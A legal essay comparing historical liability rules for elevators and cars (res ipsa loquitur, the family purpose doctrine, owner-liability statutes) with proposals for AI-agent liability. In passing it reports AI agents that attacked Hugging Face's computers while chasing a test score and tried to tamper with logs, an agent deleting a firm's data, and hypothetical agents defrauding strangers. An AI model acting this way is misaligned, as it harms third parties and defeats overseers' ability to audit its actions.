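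Juries sometimes held the building's owner liable rather than the elevator company. In Correia's case, the jury awarded $300,000 against Johns Hopkins and found that its maintenance firm, Schindler, had not been negligent. Owners can sometimes avoid liability too. New York State courts let injured guests sue a hotel that had transferred responsibility for its elevator, but only if the hotel knew or should have known about the fault. Without evidence of that, a victim there has to rely on res ipsa loquitur.

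A non-delegable duty would fit cases where a business uses a rented AI agent to serve its customers, because the customers know the business but may never have heard of the developer. The business could then try to recover any damages it paid from the developer, as the Dallas owner could from Otis, but a small business may have had to accept a contract that limits the developer's liability.

### Inspectors and automatic cars

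Legislatures as well as courts regulated elevator safety. Early statutes covered rope strength, brake design and operator qualifications, according to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Many states prohibited anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute.

As Manice's second trial showed, regular inspection also helps a careful owner in court. But in *Bogendoerfer v. Jacobs*, a New York case from 1904, the judge thought the case for inferring negligence was even stronger where nobody had properly inspected the machinery for years. Service records can help either side. In *Otis Elevator Company v. Mrs. Emma L. Jackson and Willie C. Jackson*, Otis's serviceman wrote "Reason unknown" in his report after a car fell in Atlanta, and he had found nothing wrong two days earlier either. The plaintiffs' expert used older service records and testimony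 about a popping noise to argue otherwise.

AI agents have no comparable system of inspection. An insurer that covered an agent's mistakes would have good reason to examine the agent, as Manice's insurers examined his elevator, but a court today will usually have to rely on the developer's own tests.

Automatic elevators removed the attendant, so a jury could no longer blame an accident on a careless operator. Courts still allowed the inference of negligence. In *Haag v. Harris* (1935), a Supreme Court of California case, a visitor opened the door of an automatic elevator and fell into the shaft, although the doors had safety locks. Passengers partly caused other accidents. In a 1951 Maryland case, a woman was hurt stepping into an elevator car that another passenger had stopped about a foot below the floor. She could not show that the elevator was defective.

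Johns Hopkins argued in 2007 that the highest degree of care no longer made sense for elevators that passengers operate themselves. According to a later opinion in *Johns Hopkins Hospital v. Correia*, the Maryland judges saw "no principled reason" to reduce the duty because of technological advances. By the same reasoning, a business that replaces a clerk with an AI agent should owe its customers as much care as before.

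### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow a similar inference for AI. Under his malfunction rule, a victim who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the jury could still decide for the developer.

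Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first is conduct that closely resembles a human's and would be a serious wrong, such as a crime, if a human did it. The second is conduct that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. An agent that broke into a stranger's computers would meet both definitions, while one that booked a flight for the wrong day would probably meet neither.

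He argues that such a failure is strong evidence of negligence, because either the developer omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or it knew about the risk and released the model anyway. He also worries about how victims would find experts, since many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for AI companies, may own shares in them, or need the companies' permission to study their systems.

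A possible drawback is that victims who need less evidence will uncover less of it, so the public will learn less about how companies manage risk. Ramakrishnan thinks victims will investigate anyway, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase their award. Several families suing OpenAI over suicides, for example, allege that it rushed its safety testing.

He also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably taken reasonable care. This would matter most when neither side has much evidence. Under the weaker version, jurors could still side with a developer that offered no explanation.

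### Agents that fail despite care

The inference of negligence is reliable only if careful developers' agents rarely malfunction. The invented numbers below show how much its reliability depends on this. In both rows, one machine in ten has a careless operator or developer.

| Machine | Accidents among 10,000 run or built carelessly | Accidents among 90,000 run or built carefully | Share of accidents involving carelessness |
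|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 10 (1 in 1,000) | 0.9 (1 in 100,000) | 92% |
| AI agents | 200 (2 in 100) | 900 (1 in 100) | 18% |

In this example, carelessness doubles the risk from the agents, but more than four-fifths of their accidents still involve careful developers, so a jury that inferred negligence from the accident alone would usually be wrong. Nobody knows the real figures for agents. OpenAI's claim that every major lab has found the same problem might mean that agents, like flywheels, can fail even when their developers are careful, or that every lab has been careless.

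Ramakrishnan's focus on serious wrongs doesn't entirely solve this problem, because serious failures aren't always preventable. The flywheel failure, for example, also killed someone. Cullen's approach is more helpful, since he let the jury consider the circumstances as well as the injury. If an agent suddenly runs one destructive command, its developer may still have been careful. But carelessness is a much more likely explanation if hundreds of agents attack another company for more than two days and their developer doesn't notice.

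A developer could still win as Manice did, by showing that it had tested the model well, monitored it and followed up on warnings. The malfunction rule, like ordinary negligence law, would therefore mainly encourage precautions that a developer can document.

### Shared control and missing logs

Ramakrishnan prefers a newer version of res ipsa loquitur, under which courts ask whether such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. He does not think courts should ask who had exclusive control, as they do under one traditional version, because control is weak evidence of whether a developer was negligent.

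That works well when one company does everything, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. It works less well when the accident suggests that somebody was careless but not who, as when an agent deletes a customer's records. In *Bond*, the non-delegable duty solved this because the owner had to pay even if only Otis was at fault. The malfunction rule would need a similar duty for deployers. The rule would also be harder for a firm like PocketOS to use after its own agent deleted its data, because the firm's choices might have contributed to the loss.

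The rule's best feature is its effect on evidence. Cullen allowed the inference partly because an owner in sole control of a machine can find out what went wrong, while the victim cannot. That reason applies even more strongly to a developer that holds the logs of what its agent did. Keeping few logs would no longer protect a company, because it would have trouble rebutting the inference without them. But logs may show each command an agent ran without showing whether better training would have prevented it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tried to tamper with logs.

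Hugging Face would face another obstacle, because the malfunction rule helps a victim prove that a developer broke a duty of care only if that duty already exists. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, but the company still has to spend money investigating. He thinks tort law currently offers no remedy, and that a court that wanted to provide one would have to create a new duty, borrowing from the federal hacking statute.

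### Does AI need its own statute?

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators should leave AI liability to the general rules of the common law, and he uses elevators as a cautionary tale. In his account, courts could handle elevator accidents with ordinary negligence principles, but public fear led legislatures to pass many detailed statutes that were soon outdated. For instance, Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning.

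Dickinson sees several options in existing law for AI accidents that nobody can explain. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who might have insurance. They could also extend strict product liability or use res ipsa loquitur. He points to the lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly. In 2013 a federal court let the litigation proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug.

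Dickinson is right that courts could do a good deal without new legislation. Judges could adopt the malfunction rule themselves, which Ramakrishnan presents as a modest extension of existing law. But the history of elevators supports Dickinson less than he suggests. The laws he mocks were silly, but that doesn't show that rules about brakes and ropes were silly too, and he gives no accident figures. General principles also didn't produce one clear answer, since states still disagreed about the owner's duty more than a century after *Treadwell*.

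Dickinson's stronger objection is that detailed laws can lock in old technology and protect large companies that help write them. This is a real danger for AI, where a compulsory safety test could be obsolete within a year. Ramakrishnan nevertheless wants government or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt, because fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating risks. A law that only required companies to keep their agents' logs for several years would be less likely to become outdated, and it would give courts better evidence whichever liability rule they used.

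## The family purpose doctrine

Unlike an elevator, a car can leave its owner's property and hurt someone miles away while another person is driving. On 25 September 1905, nineteen-year-old Percy Pybus drove Martin Amorous's car at high speed into a group of children in an Atlanta street and killed a boy named Branch Lewis. A court convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter. The boy's mother sued Amorous and the two men who ran the garage where he kept the car, alleging that Amorous's son had handed the car to Pybus.

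The plaintiff lost in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), decided by the Court of Appeals of Georgia. Her lawyers wanted the court to class cars with ferocious animals, which would have put a much heavier duty on owners. Judge Powell replied that people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them", not the ferocity of the cars.

The mother also argued that letting Pybus take the car had made him the defendants' agent. Powell thought this plainly did not follow, because permission to use something is not an instruction to do a job. He also could not hold the defendants liable for leaving the car where Pybus could get it, because Pybus was old enough to be responsible for his own recklessness. The mother could have sued Pybus, but few nineteen-year-olds have the money to pay damages for a death.

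### The chauffeur's joyride

Respondeat superior already made an employer liable when his chauffeur drove carelessly on an errand for him. Some courts also presumed that a chauffeur driving his employer's car was at work, which helped victims who did not know why he was on the road.

The owner could defeat that presumption by showing that the chauffeur was out for his own purposes. In a federal case that Powell cited, a car broke down on the way from Atlantic City to Philadelphia, and the owner left his driver to repair it and drive it the rest of the way. While waiting for a ferry, the driver took someone about a mile back up the road and hit a horse and buggy. The owner was not liable, though he probably would have been if the driver had hit the buggy on his way to the ferry.

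A son or daughter driving for pleasure was not an employee, and the common law did not make parents liable for a child's wrongs merely because they were parents. An owner could be liable for his own negligence in lending his car to an unfit driver, but that did not help someone injured by a normally competent driver's careless mistake.

### Recreation as the father's business

Courts filled this gap by treating family outings as the father's business. In *Daily v. Maxwell* (1911), a Missouri Court of Appeals case, sixteen-year-old Ernest Maxwell took four friends for a ride in his father's new Oldsmobile. He rounded a corner in St. Joseph so fast that he frightened a horse, which bolted and threw Ida Daily out of her buggy. A jury awarded her $1,000 against both father and son.

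Judge Johnson accepted that the father would not have been liable for a hired chauffeur on a joyride. But Ernest was the father's son, had his permission, and was using the car for one of the purposes the father kept it for. Johnson reasoned that parents provide their children with recreation just as they provide food and schooling, so Ernest was doing his father's work when he drove his friends around.

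Two years later, the Washington Supreme Court applied the same idea to a daughter in *Birch v. Abercrombie* (1913). Frances Abercrombie was driving her lunch guests home in the family's electric car when she hit Julia Birch, who was crossing a street in Spokane. Frances's parents had told her some weeks earlier that they would rather she didn't drive, because it strained her nerves, but the jury found that she still had their consent. Judge Ellis saw no difference between Frances and a chauffeur hired to drive the family, since both would be using the car for the purpose for which the owner had bought it.

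Ellis also argued that if owners were liable for their chauffeurs but not for their children, they would have a reason not to hire a competent chauffeur, even if they knew their families drove badly. He called a rule with that result "callously technical".

The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amy Young v. Kenneth/Barbara Beck* (2011) sets out the elements of what became known as the family purpose doctrine. Together with the driver's negligence, they require a victim to show that:

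1. The defendant is the head of a family.
2. The defendant provides a car for the family's general use, pleasure and convenience.
3. A family member was using it for a family purpose with the defendant's permission, which the defendant may have given expressly or by implication.
4. That family member drove negligently and caused the injury.

The head of the family is then liable without having done anything wrong. The table shows how the early cases differed from respondeat superior.

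| Who was driving, and why | Owner liable under respondeat superior? | Owner liable under the family purpose doctrine? |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur on the owner's errand | Yes | Not needed |
| Chauffeur on a joyride | No | No |
| Son or daughter out for pleasure | No | Yes |
| Friend who has borrowed the car | No | Usually no |

Neither Daily nor Birch kept her verdict on appeal. The Missouri court ordered a new trial in Daily's case because the trial judge had told the jury that cars on public roads were dangerous as a matter of law. The Washington Supreme Court reversed Birch's judgment, in a decision it later modified, because her side had let the jury learn that the Abercrombies were insured. The principle still spread quickly. Georgia adopted it in *Griffin v. Russell* (1915), only eight years after *Lewis*, and Arizona followed in *Benton v. Regeser* (1919).

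### "Rather a fantastic notion"

Other courts thought the theory was a fiction. New York's highest court rejected it in *Van Blaricom v. Dodgson* (1917), though a state statute later made owners liable. Missouri's Supreme Court overruled *Daily*. It pointed out that a man might keep a car for the members of a club, and nobody would say that a member who took it for a drive was working for him.

The Illinois Supreme Court attacked the doctrine most fully in *Arkin v. Page* (1919). Twenty-year-old George Page had taken his father's car to ask about enrolling in a summer school in Chicago. On the way he ran over and fatally injured Annie Marie Christiansen, who was three and a half. The administrator of her estate dropped the claim against George at trial and won $1,700 from his father.

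Justice Dunn overturned the judgment. He called it "rather a fantastic notion" that a son driving alone for his own pleasure was acting as his father's agent. If that were true, he wrote, a father would also be liable when his children carelessly used the golf clubs, guns or rowing boats he had given them. Dunn also relied on a New Jersey case's explanation that employers are liable because they control how their employees work. A father who merely lets his son take the car does not have that control.

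The dissenting judges answered that golf clubs are used on private land, but a car is driven on public streets, where its owner must expect that careless driving may kill someone. They thought providing a car for the family was as much a father's business as providing food and clothing.

The best defence of the doctrine hardly depends on agency. In *King v. Smythe* (1918), which Dunn quoted at length, the Supreme Court of Tennessee reasoned that a judgment against a son or daughter without property "would be an empty form". The father could pay, and he could also set conditions on his family's use of the car or forbid it. Owners who knew they would be liable would be more careful about whom they let drive. The court considered fairness between the parties more important than "some esoteric theory" of agency.

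Dunn conceded that this argument might be sound, but said it had nothing to do with the law of master and servant. He was right about that, and courts would have been clearer if they had said they were creating a new rule for cars. But his objection is mainly about who should make such a rule, and it does not show that *King* was wrong about the owner's control or the child's inability to pay damages. The agency fiction also left an owner free of liability for his chauffeur's joyride. The reasoning in *King* would make him liable, because an owner can dismiss a chauffeur at least as easily as he can discipline a son.

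### Why Arizona kept the doctrine

The Arizona Supreme Court reconsidered the doctrine after 17-year-old Jason Beck seriously injured Amy Young while driving an SUV his parents had provided. After an earlier accident, they had told him not to drive his friends around. About a month later, his mother let him drive to a friend's house to spend the night. Instead he drove several friends around while they threw eggs at houses and parked cars. He then took one friend's girlfriend home and hit Young's car on the way to drop off someone else.

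The Becks argued that Jason had broken their rules and was driving for his own amusement. The court replied that one family member's pleasure counts as a family purpose. It also held that parents do not escape liability just because a child ignores their restrictions. Otherwise, parents could protect themselves by announcing limits they never meant to enforce. The court left room for exceptions by declining to presume that permission covers every later use, no matter how grossly the driver violates its terms.

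Arizona had abolished most joint liability in 1987, which gave the Becks an argument that was harder for the court to answer. Each defendant now pays only for its own share of the fault, unless the person at fault was its "agent or servant", and the Becks said Jason was neither. Arizona's lower courts had agreed that the agency theory was weak, and one had called it "the purest of fictions". But the Supreme Court had adopted the family purpose doctrine on that theory in 1919, and it would not assume that the legislature had meant to abolish the doctrine without clearly saying so.

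The Becks also argued that compulsory insurance had made the doctrine unnecessary. The court noted that Arizona then required only $15,000 of coverage per injured person, too little to fully compensate the victim of a serious accident. It still saw value in encouraging parents to make sure their children drive safely, though it cited no evidence that the doctrine had reduced accidents.

Young's case shows how far the doctrine can go. *21.11 Family Purpose Doctrine*, a section of an Arizona legal treatise, gives other examples. In one, a court applied the doctrine to an 18-year-old who had a job and had bought his own car with some help from his parents. In another, a court held a husband liable for his late wife's careless driving.

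In 2011 the Arizona Supreme Court counted 14 states that recognised the doctrine as common law: Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Kentucky, Nebraska, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oregon, South Carolina, Tennessee, Washington and West Virginia. At least nine jurisdictions had statutes with a similar or broader effect. Florida's courts had gone further on their own by making owners liable for anyone who drove with permission.

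### An AI agent for the household

When a parent pays for an AI agent that shops, answers letters and pays bills for everyone in the house, the arrangement looks a lot like providing a family car.

| | Family car | Household AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | A parent buys and maintains the car | A parent pays the subscription and connects the accounts |
| General permission | The family may use it without asking about each trip | The agent may act without asking about each purchase or message |
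| Benefit | Outings and errands | Errands and paperwork |
| Control | The parent can teach the driver or take away the keys | The parent can restrict or cancel the agent, but cannot retrain it |
| Who was careless | The family member who was driving | Perhaps nobody in the household |

The doctrine transfers easily if a family member gives a careless instruction and the agent merely carries it out. For example, a teenager might tell the agent to get a refund from a small shop by any means necessary, and the agent might flood the shop with false complaints. The agent is like the car and the teenager is like the driver, so a court could ask whether the instruction was negligent and, if so, make the parent pay. However, the shop would also have to overcome courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely financial losses.

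If the teenager asked only for a polite refund request and the agent sent the false complaints anyway, the agent would be more like Jason Beck. The parent provided the agent and gave it general permission, but no family member was careless. The family purpose doctrine does not cover this case, because it only transfers liability for a person's negligence.

*Lewis* also helps the owner of an AI agent less than it helped Amorous. Powell wrote that cars are usually harmless "until human agency intervenes", and he blamed the accident on Pybus, a responsible person who could be sued. An AI agent can do harm without a person operating it, and the victim cannot sue the agent.

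A court could extend the doctrine by treating the agent as a member of the family, but this would give much of the incentive to prevent harm to households, when the developer can prevent it more efficiently. Suppose a million households use the same agent, and in each household it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing an outsider $10,000. The expected annual loss is $10 per household, or $10 million in total. The developer could halve the risk by spending $2 million a year on better training, which would prevent $5 million in losses. A household could halve its own risk by checking every message and payment, but few people would do that work to save $5 a year.

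If only the household is liable, the developer will pay for the training only if customers can tell which agent is safer. Customers who can tell should be willing to pay up to $5 each for the added safety, which would easily cover the cost. A parent can learn something about how a child drives by riding along for an hour, but an hour with an AI agent reveals little about a failure that occurs in one household in a thousand each year.

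*King*'s argument about money also supports suing the developer instead of the family. The doctrine made the father pay because he was usually richer than his child. An AI agent has no money, and its developer usually has far more than the family and can do more to change the agent's behaviour.

The Arizona decision's treatment of unenforced instructions would suit AI agents well. A business might tell its agent never to break the law or spend more than $500, and then argue that an agent that did either was acting without permission. If the business had given the agent a payment card with no limit, the spending instruction would be like the Becks' rule about driving friends, while a $500 limit on the card would be more like taking away the keys. A court that disregarded unenforced instructions would give deployers a reason to put real limits on what their agents can do.

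### The agent as an employee

A more general approach would apply respondeat superior to AI agents directly. Lior (2020) argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that an AI is like an employee who cannot pay damages, so its principal, the person or company it works for, should pay instead. Scholars have also compared AI systems to products, animals, slaves and legal persons, but Lior thinks all these comparisons lead to the same result, because in each case the law must find a human who was in control.

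Lior's argument for making the principal pay is mainly about incentives. A victim can rarely take precautions against a machine she knows nothing about, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI. Liability would therefore affect both how carefully the principal uses the AI and how often.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, reaches a similar rule from a concern about fairness. Machines that learn may cause harm that no designer or user could foresee, and ordinary negligence law would leave the loss with a blameless victim. Huberman proposes treating these machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood". They would have no rights or property, but the law could count their conduct as wrongful and make whoever deployed them pay for the harm. Huberman does not think the law should treat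 them like explosives or wild animals, because some of them, such as self-driving cars, will probably be safer than the people they replace.

Under this rule, a hospital whose records an agent had unforeseeably broken into could recover damages even from a careful deployer.

But the joyride problem would return, because employees are outside the scope of their work when they act independently and don't intend to serve the employer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and, along the way, defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. The person who sent the agent would probably not be liable, because the fraud has so little to do with the party.

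Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes a similar limit. Users would be responsible for their agents' actions unless an agent wildly exceeded its task, as defined by the user agreement and the instructions. A user who asks for a flight would ordinarily be responsible for the booking. If the agent seriously departed from the task, such as by kidnapping an airline executive's son and demanding tickets as ransom, courts would decide whether the user or the developer should pay.

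That limit may be fair to the user, but it is a poor way to encourage alignment, because the further an agent strayed from its task, the stronger its deployer's defence would be. The Hugging Face attack might still fall within the scope of the agents' work, since they were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had set. An agent that pursued its own goal would be more like the chauffeur who turned back from the ferry.

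Courts could avoid much of this problem by borrowing from the family purpose cases, in which liability depends on general permission to use the car, not the reason for each trip. They could ask whether the deployer put the agent to work and gave it the access it misused. The party host would then be liable if the agent committed the fraud through an email account the host had connected. That would be hard on an ordinary consumer, but reasonable for a business that had chosen to use agents instead of staff.

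### Who is the employer?

Huberman would make the deployer liable. Lior would hold liable whoever controls the AI, which could be several principals at once. The choice matters because a deployer can restrict an agent but cannot retrain it.

Treating the developer as the principal would fit best when the agent runs on the developer's own servers. It would not work for a model whose weights the developer has published. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a charity that gives a young man job training. If the man later commits a wrong while working for someone else, he is not acting for the charity. The developer might have been careless to publish the model, but that would be the developer's own negligence rather than a wrong committed on its behalf.

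Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability often draws attention to the wrong party's conduct. Suppose a chatbot relies on a bad database its developer supplied and tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the chatbot had good reason to trust the database, it was not negligent, and there is no wrong for which the developer could be vicariously liable. But the developer may still have been careless in supplying the database.

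A victim could also sue for negligence, which would solve that problem. Ramakrishnan replies that adding vicarious liability would still distort the developer's choices. To stop criminals from using a model for cyberattacks, a developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, or check users' identities before giving them access to a less restricted version. Vicarious liability gives the developer more reason to choose the training, because training makes the model's own behaviour look more careful, even if identity checks would prevent at least as many attacks.

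He is right that this could make people less safe in some cases. But it might also partly correct ordinary negligence law's bias toward alarms and sandboxes, especially when agents do something their users never asked for, where identity checks are of little use.

### What makes a machine negligent?

Respondeat superior applies only when the employee has committed a wrong. Even under the family purpose doctrine, Birch's lawyers had to persuade the jury that Frances had driven carelessly, for example by failing to sound her bell in time. To sue the deployer of an AI agent on the same theory, a victim would have to show that the agent fell below some standard of conduct, and it is not obvious what that standard should be.

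Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that asking whether a model was careless can be difficult, and perhaps meaningless. He accepts that a model can sometimes seem negligent, because it considers a risk and gives it too little weight. But a model may also produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could follow.

The lack of visible reasoning may be less of a problem than he suggests. Courts can find a driver negligent without knowing what the driver was thinking. As Huberman points out, courts in tort cases judge outward conduct by an objective standard and do not inquire into a person's character. A court could therefore ask whether the agent's action would have been negligent if an employee had taken it.

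Some scholars would instead compare error rates and treat a diagnostic model as negligent if it made more mistakes than competent doctors. Ramakrishnan objects that if almost all doctors started using the same model, their error rate would be the model's, and the model could never fall below the standard.

Comparing error rates would also weaken incentives while people still do the work without AI. Suppose a company's staff make 50 careless mistakes in 10,000 tasks, and each mistake costs an outsider $1,000. An agent makes 20, all of which a careful person would have avoided. The company must choose between its staff, the agent and an improved agent that makes 10 such mistakes.

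| Who does the work | Company pays if courts compare error rates | Company pays if courts judge each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent | $0 | $20,000 |
| Improved agent | $0 | $10,000 |

The staff figures are the same because ordinary respondeat superior applies to staff. If courts compared the agent's error rate with the staff's, the company would switch to the agent but would gain nothing by improving it. If courts judged each mistake, the company would still save $30,000 by switching, and would be willing to spend up to $10,000 on the improvement. Judging each mistake therefore seems better, at least for work that people used to do.

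Comparing an AI with an employee is less useful when the AI does work that nobody did before. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI that runs every system in a house and malfunctions, causing the house to burn down. No person has quite the same job. A court could compare the AI with other AIs, but it would have to decide whether to include only models of the same design, only models doing the same task, or also the software that connects a model to its tools. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose.

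In such cases, a legislature that wants the deployer to pay would do better to impose strict liability openly. Lior describes the proposal to use respondeat superior as a strict liability regime. If the proposal made the principal pay even when the AI's conduct would not have been wrongful in a human, it would go well beyond employers' liability for their employees, and the comparison with employment would no longer justify it.

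### Fraud and other deliberate wrongs

A wrong is easier to identify when an agent does something that would be deliberate wrongdoing in a person. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could treat an AI that hires a hitman as having committed an intentional wrong. In his view, a system that takes steps toward a goal has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

He concedes that vicarious liability has an advantage here. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. Even if the developer had tested the agent carelessly, the stranger would probably lose a negligence case, because the loss was purely financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), for example, accountants had carelessly audited a company's books, but a lender that relied on their report could not recover its losses. Vicarious liability would avoid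 this problem, because fraud victims can recover financial losses.

The same approach could help Hugging Face. If a court accepted that breaking into its computers would have been an intentional wrong if an employee had done it, and that the agents were acting within the scope of their work, OpenAI would have to pay without proof that its alarms, sandboxes or training were inadequate.

Ramakrishnan would still rather expand negligence law. He proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He compares this to *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud. The court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known the employee was especially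 likely to commit fraud. A negligence duty could also extend to others at fault, such as a testing firm that did a grossly inadequate job. Vicarious liability would not cover the testing firm, because it is not the agent's employer.

The disadvantage is that a victim would again have to prove carelessness, although Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would make that easier. A developer that trained and tested its agent with reasonable care would not have to pay for the fraud, whereas an equally careful employer would have to pay for fraud by an employee.

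## Statutes making car owners liable for other drivers

The family purpose doctrine usually did not make owners liable when a friend borrowed the car and hurt someone, and it relied on the fiction that a son out for a drive was doing his father's work. Legislatures could solve both problems by making owners liable for anyone who drove with their permission. The victim still had to prove that the driver was negligent, but it no longer mattered whether the driver was related to the owner or doing the owner's work.

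### Michigan's two attempts

Michigan's first statute, passed in 1909, made an owner liable for anyone's negligent driving, even without the owner's permission, unless somebody had stolen the car. In August 1910, William Thomas's car was at a Grand Rapids factory for repairs when a workman took it out for a test and a colleague then took over the steering. The car got out of control and hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk. A jury found Thomas liable along with the workmen and their employers.

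In *Daugherty v. Thomas* (1913), Justice Stone of the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the owner-liability provision was unconstitutional because it took Thomas's property without due process of law. The exception for stolen cars was too narrow to save it. Taking a car without permission but with no intent to steal it was a separate felony in Michigan, so an owner might have to pay for harm caused by a joyrider, even one who went to prison for taking the car. Stone objected to making a careful owner pay for the acts of "a mere stranger or a wilful trespasser".

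Stone also thought that the law could not ordinarily make people liable without fault, and cited state decisions against strict liability for animals killed by trains. This argument was weaker, since the US Supreme Court had upheld Missouri's strict liability for railroad fires in 1897. But he added that an exception for cars taken without authority would have fixed the problem.

Michigan's legislature followed his advice in 1915 with a new statute that made owners liable only if the driver had their "express or implied consent or knowledge". The test case involved a car that a brewery had lent to the Detroit Axle Company, whose employee drove it into a wagon and a team of horses. The brewery's lawyers repeated Judge Powell's line from *Lewis v. Amorous* that people should fear drivers, not cars.

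Justice Moore used much the same idea against them in *Stapleton v. Independent Brewing Co.* (1917). He wrote that a car would not "shy, balk, back up, or run away" if someone managed it properly, but a reckless driver could make it do all of these. Owners should therefore know how well a borrower drives, and refuse to lend the car if they have doubts. This is a better reason for liability than the agency fiction, though it assumes the owner chooses the driver. The brewery had lent its car to a company and may never have met the driver.

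### New York's rule and the Supreme Court

New York's highest court had rejected the family purpose doctrine and left the problem to the legislature, which passed a statute in 1924. The rule is now section 388 of the New York Vehicle and Traffic Law, *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner* (2023). An owner is liable for the negligence of anyone who uses the vehicle with the owner's permission, express or implied, "in the business of such owner or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" extend liability to permitted trips unrelated to the owner's business, which settled the dispute over chauffeurs who drove for their own pleasure. The statute sets no dollar limit on this liability, and the owner's insurance policy must cover it.

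The US Supreme Court considered the New York rule in *Young v. Masci* (1933). Young, who lived in New Jersey, had lent his car there to Michael Balbino for a day without restricting its use. Balbino drove to New York and negligently hit Masci. New Jersey law would not have made Young liable, and he argued that New York could not impose liability on an owner who had stayed at home and had no business dealings with the driver.

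Justice Brandeis disagreed. A jury could find that Young had allowed Balbino to take the car to New York, and by allowing it Young had accepted the consequences under New York law. A person who sets harm in motion from another state can be liable, Brandeis wrote, "whether the means employed be a responsible agent or an irresponsible instrument". He also thought a state could protect people beyond the limits of agency law, which many courts had found inadequate for car accidents.

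That reasoning would help a state that wanted to make deployers liable for AI agents, because the state wouldn't have to decide whether an agent is more like an employee or a tool. The state would still have to show a connection with the deployer. Young had let his car be driven into New York, and Brandeis declined to say how far the principle went. A business that lets its agent browse the whole internet has arguably let it act in every state, while a business that confines its agent to its own computers could more easily argue that it hasn't.

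Brandeis noted that South Carolina and Tennessee sometimes gave the victim a claim against the car itself. A similar claim against a rented AI agent would be nearly useless, because the agent has no resale value to its deployer.

### Florida's dangerous instrumentality

Florida's judges reached a similar rule without a statute. Barrow, the cashier of the Southern Cotton Oil Company, drove a company car into Pensacola each day to do its banking and have lunch. One day, while running an errand for a young woman he often drove to work, he hit a motorcyclist named Anderson. The company argued that Barrow was on his own business.

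In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court upheld a $7,500 verdict for Anderson. The judges classed a car on a public highway as a dangerous instrumentality, which made its owner liable for the negligence of anyone trusted to operate it. They conceded that parked cars were "almost as harmless as canary birds", but thought the danger should be judged by cars in use.

New figures on deaths supported the judges. Huddy (1909), in *The Law of Automobiles*, had shared the common view among lawyers that cars were not dangerous machines. According to the Florida opinion, he had originally relied on Chicago figures from 1905, when cars caused only five of the 3,482 deaths reported to the coroner. In 1919, cars killed 420 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and railroads killed 208. The decision fits well with Gifford's model, in which more frequent injuries create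 pressure to change liability rules.

It fits other states less well, because their courts saw the same accidents and mostly did not follow Florida. A passage in *Bowerman v. Sheehan*, a 1928 Michigan case, suggests one reason. People had treated cars as dangerous when they were unfamiliar, but had to abandon that view once cars began to replace the family horse. Two of Florida's judges also dissented, because they thought Anderson's lawyers had argued the case only under respondeat superior and that a broader rule should come from the legislature.

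Florida courts have since applied the doctrine to trucks, buses and golf carts. According to the Florida Senate's *SB 1388*, an analysis of a 2023 bill, the factors courts consider include a machine's particular dangers and how heavily the legislature has regulated it. Once a court applies the doctrine to a type of machine, the owner is liable whatever the facts of the case.

AI agents would fit this doctrine awkwardly. Legislatures have regulated them lightly so far, and many of the reported losses have been financial. The category is also too broad, since the same model may sort invoices for one business and control industrial equipment for another. A court could instead consider a particular use, but the doctrine would then lose much of its simplicity.

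### What counts as permission?

Under owner-liability rules, the parties argued about whether the driver had the owner's permission rather than whose business the driver was on. Permission was often implied. In *Leppard v. O'Brien*, a New York case, two people had bought a car together, and the court thought the joint purchase meant that each had permission to drive it whenever convenient.

Owners could also be liable when drivers disobeyed their instructions. Michigan's 1915 statute conclusively presumed consent when the driver was a member of the owner's immediate family. In *Hawkins v. Ermatinger*, a father offered evidence that his fifteen-year-old son had taken the car against his express orders. *Automobiles* (1921), a note in the Michigan Law Review, reports that the evidence was inadmissible, although the state supreme court was divided. Florida took a similar approach but didn't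 limit it to families, and its court ruled in 1937 that an owner who had once consented was liable "no matter where the driver goes, stops, or starts".

The presumption in *Hawkins* seems harsh, because the boy's use of the car resembled the unauthorised use that troubled Stone in *Daugherty*. But it helps victims, who cannot easily disprove an account of a conversation between a father and son. The case of an actual thief is much simpler, because the owner did not choose the driver at all.

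Another problem, older than cars, arose when a borrower lent the vehicle to someone else. In *Camp v. Rogers*, a nineteenth-century Connecticut case that Stone discussed, a livery stable hired out a horse and carriage for a few hours. The customer drove on the wrong side of the road and killed a woman's horse. A statute made the vehicle's owner pay if the driver could not. Justice Loomis worried that an owner who lent a carriage to a friend would have to pay for harm caused by a stranger the friend had lent it to, or even by the stranger's servant. He avoided this by reading "owner" to mean whoever had control of the carriage.

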